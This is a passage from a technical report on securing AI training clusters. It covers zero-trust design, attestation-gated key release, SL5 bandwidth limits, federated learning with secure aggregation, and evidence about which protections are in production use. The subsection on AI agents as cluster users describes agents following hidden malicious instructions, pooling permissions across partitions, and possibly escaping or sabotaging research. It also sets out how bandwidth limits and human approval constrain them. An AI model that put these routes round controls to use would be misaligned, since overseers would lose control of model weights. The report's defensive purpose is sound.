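An intruder with a stolen administrator account can bypass most of the cryptography described so far. Zero trust tries to limit how much one such account or machine can reach. The standard description comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, start from the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. A machine therefore earns no trust by sitting inside the owner's building or belonging to the owner. They set out seven principles:

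1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. Machines secure all their communication, wherever they are on the network.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session and carries the fewest permissions the task needs.
4. Each decision depends on current evidence, such as who is asking, what software their machine runs and how it has behaved.
5. The owner monitors the security of every machine and trusts none by default.
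6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the owner keeps re-evaluating both.
7. The owner collects data about machines, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

A "policy decision point" decides whether to grant a request, and a "policy enforcement point" opens or blocks the connection. Everyone past the enforcement point is in what Rose and colleagues call an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport, where passengers who have cleared security mix freely at the gates. The zone should be as small as possible, because no further checks take place inside it.

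### Slow decisions and fast enforcement

Checking each request works well for a web service, which already runs software on every request and can tolerate a few milliseconds of delay, but RDMA traffic has no software in its path. An 800-gigabit network card sends about 24 million packets a second. If a policy engine took one millisecond to check each packet, it would have 24,000 checks in progress for that card alone.

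The cluster's owner usually decides whether to trust a machine when it joins the job, and hardware enforces that decision afterwards. The network card holds a key or a table of permitted connections and drops any packet that doesn't match. This fits the NIST principles reasonably well, since Rose and colleagues accept that the owner may have evaluated a requester "sometime recently" rather than immediately before each transaction. Machines inside the training job are then trusted because they passed the check on entry. The owner can repeat the check by issuing credentials that expire, so that each worker has to pass it again every hour or so.

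Credential expiry alone does little to prevent model theft. An intruder who takes over a worker just after it renews its credentials could copy out a 200 GB model in two seconds over an 800-gigabit-per-second link. The owner also has to restrict where a worker can send data.

### One server joining a run

Suppose a server fails in the middle of a run and a new one takes its place.

| Step | What happens | What breaks without it |
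|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | The server proves that it holds secret keys fused into its chips, and the owner finds it on a list of registered machines | An attacker can enrol a machine of their own |
| Attestation | A verifier checks the signed record of the server's firmware and software | A registered server can join with a tampered driver that copies every gradient |
| Workload identity | The training process receives a short-lived certificate in its own name | Another program on the same server can pose as the worker |
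| Key release | A key broker sends the keys for the model, the data and the network | The keys have to be on the server beforehand, and anyone who copies its disk gets them |
| Network partition | The network's controller lets the server's cards reach only the cards in the same job | Any machine in the cluster can send packets to the worker |
| Communication group | The job's coordinator gives the worker a number and its neighbours' addresses | A stranger can take the worker's place in the ring and receive the totals |
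| Revocation | The owner cancels the certificate, removes the server from the partition and replaces shared keys | A server that has failed its checks keeps receiving gradients |

Workload identity is difficult to establish in Kubernetes, the job-scheduling software, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. (Confidential AI sells a product that addresses this problem.) An attestation covers what a virtual machine loads at launch, but Kubernetes starts individual programs later, in packages called containers. Two containers on one machine therefore present the same attestation, and a broker that checked nothing else would give either one the other's secrets. The system has to add evidence about the particular program requesting a secret.

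SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each workload a name, such as "run 12, worker 3", in a certificate that software renews automatically. Before issuing the certificate, an agent on the machine checks which process is requesting it. A stolen certificate soon expires, whereas a stolen password might work for months. But anyone who controls the signing authority can issue a certificate in any name.

The same weakness affects ordinary Kubernetes, whose control plane (the central software that manages the cluster) identifies workloads to the key broker. Confidential AI treats the control plane as hostile because it could assign a false identity or impersonate a workload. In its design, the broker releases a key only to a specific version of specific code, and the same program started with different settings doesn't receive the key. This matters in training because one changed setting could send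 checkpoints to another address.

A server should receive its keys only after it passes attestation. If it already has them, a failed attestation only produces a warning in a log. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence, in which a model stays encrypted until attestation has verified the hardware's state. NVIDIA says this design does not protect network connections between applications, so a cluster that follows it exactly may still send gradients between servers in plaintext. The key broker should therefore release the network keys along with the model's.

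A partition limits which machines can exchange packets. InfiniBand puts a 16-bit label in each packet, and a central program, the subnet manager, sets which labels each network card may use. Cards drop packets that carry any other label. The check runs at full network speed, but the label is not secret. Partitioning separates non-malicious jobs and stops an intruder who has only taken over a program, but an intruder who controls the subnet manager can put any machine in any partition. Encrypting each job's traffic with its own key protects it from that intruder, provided the subnet manager never has the key.

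When a worker joins the communication group, the coordinator should check its certificate against the list of workers in that job. NCCL's shared TLS secret is a weaker test because it shows that a machine belongs to the job but not which machine it is. The owner also can't exclude one worker without giving all the others a new secret.

Revoking a server's access has to take effect in the network hardware. Cancelling its certificate doesn't close an RDMA connection that is already open, because nothing checks the certificate again while the network cards exchange packets. Once the operator removes the server from its network partition, the remaining workers stall at the next all-reduce and have to form a new group, usually from a checkpoint. This makes operators reluctant to act on suspicion alone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that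 the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment. Decoupled DiLoCo should make revocation less disruptive, since its other learners keep training when one drops out. In any design, a revoked server may still have the model in its memory, so the owner also needs to erase that memory or take the server offline.

### Ways round the checks

An attacker who can't pass these checks may look for a service that skips them, such as the software that starts a training job. Workers find one another through a rendezvous service, which collects their addresses and assigns each worker a number. PyTorch's version has no authorisation step and sends its messages unencrypted. Its developers warn against using it on an untrusted network, because someone who can reach a distributed job may be able to run code on its workers. Automatic recovery adds to the risk, because if the software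 accepts any replacement for a failed worker, an attacker can crash one and offer their own machine instead. The owner can close this gap by putting the rendezvous service inside the job's partition and accepting only connections with a valid workload certificate.

An attacker can also go through an administrator's account. Anyone who can edit the key broker's rules can release the keys to any program. So can anyone who approves new code, if the broker trusts everything that person signs. The owner can split these powers so that the person who schedules jobs can't sign code and the person who signs code can't change the release rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for two people to approve critical operations, especially those on protected weights or their keys, but it lets each organisation decide which operations are critical.

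*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), counts firmware, which runs beneath all of this, among the most serious threats to AI data centres. A server's motherboard has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It connects to its own management network, works independently of the operating system, and can install firmware or change how the server starts. An attacker who takes over the controller can plant code that survives a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Management networks therefore need the same authentication as the training network, although owners often think of them as background infrastructure.

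A network card that encrypts RDMA traffic handles every gradient unencrypted first, so malicious firmware on the card could copy gradients or insert a false value with a valid authentication tag. The GPU's attestation doesn't cover the card. The cluster's owner has to either verify the card's firmware separately or encrypt the data before it reaches the card, which is slower because the data goes through the CPU.

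A checkpoint contains the whole model, usually with the optimiser's state, and many people and programs may be able to read the storage that holds it. A training job should encrypt its checkpoints with a key that only attested workers can obtain. It should also sign them, because an attacker who can swap a checkpoint can replace the model without altering any gradients. Some older checkpoint formats can also run code when a program loads the file. A signature doesn't prevent someone from restoring an old but genuine checkpoint, which would quietly undo days of training or bring back a flaw the owner had fixed. The coordinator can detect this by keeping its own record of the latest checkpoint's step number and hash.

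The last gap is outbound traffic. Training jobs download software packages, send measurements to dashboards and look up internet addresses, and an intruder can hide stolen data in any of these. The safe default is to block every outgoing connection except the few the job needs. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites also limit how fast data can pass through their gateways. Inspecting traffic for signs of theft is less reliable at the throughput of AI clusters, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may be infeasible there.

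### Recommendations for frontier training

Much of the security advice for companies that train the most capable models builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL3 stops criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Laboratories don't publish their level, but in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI in May 2025, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3.

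Most of these levels require strict versions of familiar measures: fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, and more monitoring. SL5 requires a different network design. Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. Under the draft, the training network has no connection to the outside world. Machines that handle protected weights sit inside it in "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. GPUs authenticate one another before exchanging data and encrypt the links between them, without relying on the server's own software. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

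The requirement with the largest consequences for gradient exchange is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit still works if every other defence fails and nobody notices, because the model is simply too large to get out in a useful time. Suppose the owner of a 200 GB model wants theft to take at least six months. The limit would be about 100 kilobits per second:

200 GB = 1.6 trillion bits, and 1.6 trillion ÷ 100,000 = 16 million seconds, or 185 days.

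But a gradient at the same precision is as large as the model, so sending one would also take 185 days, or 46 days if it were rounded to 4 bits per value. Google's four-region run trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which could also send out a stolen copy of the model in 38 to 96 seconds at two bytes per parameter. The limit can prevent theft and still allow useful gradient exchange only if the exchange is very rare or the updates are very small.

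The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each enclave to sit in a single building, forbids direct connections between enclaves, and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. They warn that training across sites may prove infeasible under these rules, and speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day by disk. At the 14 seconds per step that Asad and Grunseid measured for a model of 41 billion parameters, each site would train alone for about 6,200 steps between exchanges. The draft cites no test of such a run. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series, and ask for evidence.

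This limit seems too strict for most owners but defensible for a few. A company that fine-tunes a public model has no secret weights for the limit to protect. The draft's threat model is a state that spends up to $1 billion on stealing a model. A laboratory that expects such an attack has good reason to keep training in one building if it can find enough power there.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) was less prescriptive and proposed six measures. Two bear directly on clusters: trusted computing for AI chips, and guarantees that networks and customers' workloads stay isolated. Trusted computing would keep weights encrypted until they reach a GPU, and only authorised GPUs could decrypt them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

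In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described the design of the company's research clusters. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists a central identity service, role-based permissions in Kubernetes, separated networks and a key management service. These are sensible zero-trust controls, but they govern who can start a job and barely address the gradients exchanged while it runs.

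Trusted chips have advanced since 2024, mostly through NVIDIA's work. Thiergart and colleagues still find a gap, because Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and can't enforce that isolation alone. They also want protection against attackers who combine several authorised operations to leak data, which they say current chips lack. OpenAI has continued to ask for more, and TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that the company's hardware chief wants secure execution paths in processors, constant monitoring built into hardware, and kill switches in AI clusters.

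| Recommendation | What it asks of the cluster network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues, for SL5 | Isolated networks for training and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth | Research report, 2024 |
| OpenAI | Isolation between tenants and from untrusted networks; weights that only authorised GPUs can decrypt | One company's proposal, 2024 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | No outside connection, single-building enclaves, a bandwidth limit, encrypted GPU links, two encryption devices between sites | Preliminary draft, March 2026 |
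| Guo and Tomlinson | Separate zones for access, management, computing and storage; zero trust combined with hardware-based identity | NIST draft, July 2026 |

The NIST draft is the broadest and least specific of these. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established security standards. They recognise that training across several sites exposes traffic to interception, but none of their proposed measures specifies how to encrypt those links. More detailed standards may follow. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a security framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

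### AI agents as cluster users

Laboratories increasingly let AI agents write training code and run experiments on their clusters. Guo and Tomlinson class such agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because the agents act on their own with access that an outside attacker would have to steal. An agent can also follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads, so a laboratory can't rely on it to behave well just because it did in tests.

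Each agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare ten learning rates on a small model. The agent needs permission to submit jobs to one queue, use at most 16 GPUs until midnight, read one dataset and write to one folder. It doesn't need to create credentials, change network partitions, read other runs' checkpoints or open outside connections. If it used the researcher's account, it could probably do all of these things.

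An agent's jobs need the same limits as the agent itself. A job usually runs under its own identity, and code that an agent writes can use every permission the job has. An agent that may edit the code of a large run can therefore reach that run's weights, even if its own account can't. Attestation-gated key release helps because edited code has a different hash and gets no keys until somebody approves it. The approval must come from a person, or at least from a system that the agent can't influence. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires human approval for critical actions, and changing which code receives the model's keys is clearly a critical action.

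When many agents work at once, their combined permissions may be broad even if each agent's are narrow. If two agents can write to the same folder, they can pass data between partitions that the network keeps separate. An auditor should therefore check what a group of agents can reach together, including shared storage, job queues and log servers.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for laboratories whose AI systems do much of the research. The most capable model runs inside an enclave, but its experiments run outside, in confined environments with few privileges. Nobody, human or AI, can write and run code interactively inside the enclave. The bandwidth limit of 100 kilobits per second also constrains the agents. At four bytes per token, only about 30 agents could each send out 100 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' reasoning text before it crosses the boundary,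 or sending out only a plan that weaker models then carry out. Their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at an AI system that tries to escape or to sabotage research, but they expect the defences against states to provide much of the protection needed.

### When outsiders want to verify a run

If governments or companies agreed to limit AI training, each would want to check that the others kept their word. Some proposals would have inspectors monitor the traffic between servers. Large training runs are hard to disguise because packet sizes and timing reveal them even when the traffic is encrypted. But an operator could send dummy traffic to deceive the inspectors, and the volume of traffic doesn't show what the model is learning.

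To check more, inspectors could record the encrypted traffic and later ask for the keys to a few randomly chosen steps. They would then repeat those steps from the declared weights and data, and compare the resulting gradients with the recorded ones. The comparison needs a tolerance, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. This check also gives inspectors the weights, data and gradients that the cluster is designed to protect. Zero trust is meant to reduce the number of parties who can read the traffic, and an inspector is an additional reader who may work for a rival.

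One compromise is to do the comparison inside the secure building and release only the result. A worker could publish a 32-byte hash of each step's gradient as a commitment. With a step every 14 seconds, that takes about 18 bits per second, which fits easily within the strictest bandwidth limit. A machine inside the building would later repeat the chosen steps and report whether the hashes matched the recorded gradients. The operator would have to trust that this machine didn't leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the operator hadn't tampered with it.

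Attestation is less reliable for an inspector than for a company renting a server, because the inspector's adversary owns the hardware and has the GPUs, the memory modules and all the time needed to attack them. An operator who extracted an attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could sign a false statement about what the cluster had trained. Guo and Tomlinson want new data centres to have built-in, continuous compliance checks that users, operators and exporters can rely on, but they don't explain how the checks would withstand an operator determined to cheat.

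## Which protections are in operational use

Researchers have built and measured nearly every protection described so far, but companies have reported using only some of them in production. The grades below distinguish protections that have only been tested from those reported in use.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Research prototype | Somebody has built the method and measured it, but only in tests |
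| Product on sale | A customer can buy the method or switch it on, whether or not anyone has reported doing so |
| Documented production use | An operator has described a system that used the method for real work, and has said what the work was |
| Default | Users get the protection without asking for it |

Nearly all the evidence for production and default use comes from the companies that run the systems. A vendor's announcement counts only as evidence that a product is on sale, unless it identifies the work the product is used for. A method can have different grades for different purposes, because many companies protect the models they run for customers but few say how they protect training.

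### Secure aggregation on phones

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, is the best-documented case. Its language models suggest the next word or choose between possible spellings, and Google trained them by federated learning on users' phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty such models in use. Google also used secure aggregation to train two of them, for US English and for Spanish in Spain. Each round needed updates from at least 6,500 phones, and the next-word models had 2.4 or 4.4 million parameters, depending on the vocabulary. Each round therefore had at least 6.5 times as many participants as the largest test of the 2017 prototype, and each update had at least 24 times as many entries.

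*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later version of the protocol, in which each phone shares masks with only some of the others, made this scale easier to reach. The paper also describes a much smaller model in production with secure aggregation. This model has about 1,000 parameters and helps decide when to correct a keystroke.

Google's server could therefore technically read each phone's update for most of the twenty models. Zhang and colleagues say the service combined updates immediately, kept no log of individual ones and gave no engineer access to them. Google enforced this with access lists, code review and a rule that more than one person must approve sensitive actions. These controls are sensible, but a phone's owner has to take them on trust. When a company says it uses federated learning, an auditor still has to ask whether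 the aggregator can see individual updates.

Speed was one obstacle to wider use, since Xu and colleagues found training with secure aggregation "notably slower". Google's server also had access to the exact sum before it added the noise for differential privacy. Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model.

### Aggregators inside trusted hardware

Google has since moved some of Gboard's training into TEEs. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: cryptographic aggregation scales poorly, an operator can defeat it by adding fake participants, and users had to trust Google to add the noise correctly.

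Collecting updates in a TEE would let each phone upload on its own schedule. But *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a Google paper, notes that phones would still have to be online to contribute to training, so the model would learn more from phones that are often available.

Google's solution was to stop computing gradients on phones. In the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe, phones upload encrypted training data and TEEs in Google's data centres do the training:

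1. A key management service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, creates a pair of keys and gives phones the public one.
2. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the whole training program and hashes of the software that will run it.
3. The phone checks that the log lists both the policy and the key service's software. It then encrypts its data with the public key, ties the data to that policy, and uploads it.
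4. When training starts, the key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches the policy.
5. This "root" TEE runs the program. It checks the attestation of a set of worker TEEs, opens an encrypted channel to each, and divides the work among them.
6. The program adds noise and releases only the resulting model.

Updates now travel only between the root and its workers. An operator could still try to cancel out the noise by crashing the program and repeating a round. If the true value is 12 and three attempts release 15, 10 and 11, their average is 12, which reveals the value. The key service therefore records the last result released, and a restarted program can't resume from any point before it. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. It can resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but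 no earlier.

Training on stored data increased the number of phones that contributed. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. Of the rest, 20.5 million received no work and 6.5 million didn't finish the work they received. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

It also needed less noise, because the program could spread each phone's contributions evenly over the run. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could contribute up to eight times in the old system and up to three in the new one. For the same privacy guarantee, the noise multiplier (σ in the earlier formula) fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

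In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The privacy loss, measured in zCDP (lower is better), fell from 0.641 to 0.215. By the standard conversion, that is an ε of at most 4.7 with a δ of one in ten billion. This still allows the probability of a training outcome to differ by a factor of about 100 depending on whether one phone's data is included, but the guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, not just single examples.

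Breaking the new design's TEEs would expose more than breaking secure aggregation, because the attacker would get the training data itself rather than individual updates. The system relies on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which researchers have defeated with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. The public log lets outsiders check which programs may run, but not who can open the servers. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations. The system's keys expire, after 30 days in one example, which limits how long stored data stays readable.

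### Meta and Apple

Meta used a TEE more narrowly several years earlier. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021) describes a system in which phones still compute updates and the TEE handles only the masks. Each phone adds a random mask to its update, sends the masked update to an ordinary server, and sends the mask's 16-byte seed to the TEE. Once enough updates have arrived, the TEE regenerates the masks and gives the server their sum.

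Suppose three phones hold the values 5, 7 and 4 and choose the masks 9, 20 and 14, with arithmetic modulo 32. The server receives the masked values 14, 27 and 18, which add up to 59, or 27 modulo 32. The TEE reports the sum of the masks, which is 43, or 11 modulo 32. Subtracting 11 from 27 gives 16, the correct sum of the original values. No phone needs to know about the others, so a slow phone doesn't delay them.

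This independence was the main reason for choosing a TEE. In Meta's tests on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, processing a million updates took 131 hours when every round waited for its slowest phone and 18 hours when phones reported independently. Sending only seeds also avoids a bottleneck. Huba and colleagues estimate that copying 1,000 whole updates of 20 MB each into the TEE would take about 6.5 seconds.

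The same paper describes secure aggregation as optional, so it shows that a production system supports the protection but not how many of Meta's models use it. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) covers a related system that collects statistics and doesn't train models. Before sending anything, a phone checks the hash of the TEE's software and the TEE's starting settings, and verifies that the TEE generated its own half of the key exchange.

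Apple's use of secure aggregation is less clear. Daly and colleagues say Apple built a federated learning system that contributed to Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. According to Huba and colleagues, Apple didn't report using secure aggregation in its description of the system. This is a competitor's reading of a 2021 paper, so it is weak evidence of what Apple does now.

### Companies and hospitals training together

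MELLODDY, a European project, is the clearest example of organisations using secure aggregation together. Ten drug companies trained a shared model to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the data covered about 20 million compounds and 40,000 types of test. The companies treat nearly all of this data as trade secrets.

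Each company kept the last part of the model private, because that part reflects which tests the company runs. The companies trained the rest jointly and combined their gradients by secure aggregation after every step. The project ran on Amazon's cloud, in separate accounts and private networks.

Given one company's update, an attacker could tell with over 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular compound, which might reveal its business strategy. Secure aggregation addressed this danger by revealing only the sum of the companies' updates. The sum can still show that some company used the compound, but not which one, provided that all ten companies take part in every round.

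Oldenhof and colleagues rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much. They also decided not to defend against poisoned updates, because a company that manipulates its data may hurt its own model more than the others'. This is reasonable if every company mainly wants a good model, but the risk would not deter a company willing to spoil its own model to hold back nine competitors.

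MELLODDY shows that competitors can run secure aggregation on valuable data, but the gain from sharing may be small. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the project improved two measures of predictive performance by 4% and 2%.

Other projects are harder to grade. Daly and colleagues cite as examples a project that trained on medical records from several hospitals and another that trained fraud detection on banks' data with NVIDIA FLARE, a federated learning toolkit, but they don't say which protections either project used. They also describe Intel's OpenFL, which can run each participant's training in a TEE so that the server can check the code before accepting an update. A hospital may not have switched on every feature its toolkit offers, so an auditor should ask for the settings of the actual run.

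The same problem affects newer drug-discovery projects. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly trains models on other companies' data through its TuneLab platform, and that five companies are piloting FAITE, a project on antibodies and similar drugs. The participants share only how their data changed the model. This describes federated learning, but doesn't show whether anything protects the updates.

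### Confidential GPUs: mostly for running models

Confidential computing is already used to run finished models (inference). Daly and colleagues list Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which process phone requests in TEEs or similar environments. NVIDIA's headline figure, that confidential GPUs reach up to 98% of normal performance, is also for inference.

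There is much less evidence of operational use in training. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had "completed and verified the production deployment" of confidential computing on eight-GPU B200 servers. It says traffic between the GPUs is encrypted and customers can check both CPUs and GPUs by attestation. This is the company's own claim about what its machines can do, and it doesn't establish that anyone has trained a large model on them. Data Center Frontier's *Corvex Tests a Faster Path to Liquid-Cooled AI Infrastructure* describes the company as still "developing" confidential computing, which is hard to reconcile with a finished deployment unless "developing" refers to further features.

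Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential computing on B300 servers and on GB300 racks with 72 GPUs, but NVIDIA lists the feature as unavailable on the Grace CPUs in those racks. A buyer should therefore ask to see a valid attestation report from the exact model before ordering.

Neither Asad and Grunseid's measurements nor Google's Gboard system is an example of a large training run on confidential GPUs. The measurements, on a 41-billion-parameter model, come closest to large-scale confidential training, but they were timing tests on one server. Google's system trains models in production, but the largest has 10 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer, and Daly and colleagues expect to need GPUs for much larger models.

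### What frontier laboratories disclose

Public statements leave it unclear whether the largest training runs encrypt their gradients. Google says it encrypts data that leaves its physical boundaries, so it probably encrypted Gemini's gradients between sites. The statement doesn't cover the links between chips inside a building, which carry far more traffic.

Microsoft's technical post on Fairwater doesn't mention encryption, and Maginative's list of OpenAI's cluster controls doesn't include encryption between GPUs. OpenAI's 2024 call for trusted chips was a proposal for future hardware, not a description of its own clusters.

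None of these statements shows whether gradients cross a cluster as plaintext. A laboratory may have good reasons to keep its defences private, so silence doesn't mean its links are unencrypted. The fair grade is "unknown", and a regulator or business partner who needs an answer will have to ask the laboratory directly.

### Open runs over the internet

Open training runs typically use public text and give the finished model away, so they have little to keep secret, and the main danger is a harmful update from a stranger. The largest such run produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model that volunteers trained on the Templar network. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed, most with eight B200 GPUs. Anyone with the hardware could join, and a blockchain coordinated the run and its rewards.

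Each participant trains for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its update. Each of those entries takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block of 4,096 entries therefore shrinks from

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits,

a factor of 146, and the whole update takes about 2 GB. The participant adds what it left out to its next update, with a slight reduction.

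Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with downloads at 500 megabits per second, but downloading 17 updates of 2 GB at that speed would take about nine minutes. The figures fit much better if the speeds are in megabytes per second, so a similar run may need faster links than the paper states.

Participants put their updates in online storage, where all the others can read them. Reconstructing the training text would still be hard, because each update mixes about 11.8 million tokens, 1,440 times the model's hidden dimension.

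A validator program protects the run by checking participants' updates. It applies an update to the model and measures whether the loss on a small batch of text goes down. Each participant is assigned different data, and an update that helps more on random text than on that data gets a negative score, which discourages participants from copying one another. The system also rescales updates relative to their median size so that no single participant can dominate. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them.

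This kind of check doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the validator has to see each update. It could also miss a backdoor that ordinary text doesn't trigger.

Two earlier runs admitted only approved participants. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and used up to 14 servers with eight GPUs each. Nous Research's Psyche Consilience has 40 billion parameters. An approved participant can still send a bad update, and Lidin and colleagues don't say in their summary how either run checked for that.

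### The grades

In the table below, "research prototype" means that the source reports only tests. Somebody may be using the method without having published anything about it.

| Protection and purpose | Grade | Date of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption between a cloud provider's sites | Default | Undated | Azure, AWS and Google, on their own networks |
| TLS in NCCL | Product on sale (free software), off by default | Undated | NVIDIA's documentation |
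| Differential privacy for new Gboard language models | Default | May 2023 | Xu and colleagues |
| Secure aggregation on phones | Documented production use | May and June 2023 | Xu and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Phones' masks removed by a TEE | Documented production system, with the protection optional | November 2021 | Huba and colleagues |
| Training inside CPU-based TEEs, up to 10 million parameters | Documented production use | September 2026 | Daly and colleagues |
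| Secure aggregation between companies | Documented production use | October 2022 | Oldenhof and colleagues |
| Confidential computing for running models | Documented production use | 2024 and 2025 | Daly and colleagues, on Apple, Google and Meta |
| Confidential GPUs for large-scale training | Product on sale, with training measured only in tests | March and June 2026 | Corvex; Asad and Grunseid |
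| Scoring and rescaling updates in an open run | Documented production use | March 2026 | Lidin and colleagues |
| Zero-trust access control in a research cluster | Documented production use | June 2024 | OpenAI, as summarised by Maginative |
| HEAR, for adding encrypted gradients in a switch | Research prototype | 2023 | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption of updates | Research prototype | 2020 and 2023 | BatchCrypt; Jin and colleagues |
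| Proofs that a hidden update is small | Research prototype | 2025 | Ma and colleagues |

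## Two worked designs for training across regions and organisations

In Design A, one owner trains a large model in two rented regions. In Design B, five organisations adapt a shared model without showing one another their data. Both designs are invented, so their sizes, speeds and intervals are labelled as assumptions. Overheads come from published measurements where available.

### Design A: one owner, two regions

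*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) gives these reasons for training across data centres: power supplies and building permits limit how large one site can grow, and some training data is not allowed to leave its location.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 billion parameters | Assumption |
| Update | 16 bits per value | Assumption |
| Link between regions | 400 Gb/s each way, all of it usable | Assumption |
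| Exchange between regions | Every 500 steps | Assumption |
| Length of a step | 25 seconds | Assumption, roughly scaled up from Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-parameter model |
| Each region | 64 servers with eight B200 GPUs, and a 400-gigabit network card per GPU | Assumption |
| Ownership | A cloud provider runs both regions and the link | Assumption |

Each region first adds up its own workers' gradients, so a single total crosses the link in each direction, however many GPUs there are:

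70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB, and 140 GB × 8 ÷ 400 Gb/s = 2.8 seconds.

If the regions exchanged gradients at every step, this would add as much as 11% to a 25-second step. With local-step training and an exchange every 500 steps, it averages 2.8 ÷ 500 = 0.0056 seconds per step. Both times assume 16-bit values. *GeoMesh* (2026) describes cross-region systems as sending full-precision updates, and at 32 bits both times would double.

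*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* points out that local steps reduce total traffic but not peak bandwidth. The link would sit idle for about three and a half hours and then carry 140 GB at once. If the owner sent the update in pieces throughout the interval, the average rate would be only 0.09 Gb/s, and a much slower link would be enough.

*Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) also considers a 70-billion-parameter model in two distant regions, but splits the model's layers between them, so activations would cross the link between regions throughout every step. Design A keeps a full copy of the model in each region, which makes exchanges rare and leaves plenty of time to encrypt them.

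### What encryption adds

Juniper's *Exploring the PTX10008 400G Line Rate MACsec*, a vendor demonstration, shows MACsec adding 24 bytes to each Ethernet frame, or 32 if the frame also identifies its sender. A 9,000-byte frame normally takes up 9,020 bytes on the link, including the gap before the next one. MACsec therefore adds

24 ÷ 9,020 = 0.27%, or 7.5 milliseconds per exchange.

The routers lost no frames at 400 Gb/s, but with 66-byte frames only 78% of the link's capacity was left for ordinary traffic. The owner should therefore make sure the whole route accepts large frames.

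The provider holds the MACsec keys, so the owner also needs TLS between its own virtual machines. TLS adds 22 bytes to each record of up to 16,384 bytes, which is another 0.13%, or 3.8 milliseconds. The two layers add about 11 milliseconds to a 2.8-second transfer, or about 0.02 milliseconds per step when averaged over 500 steps.

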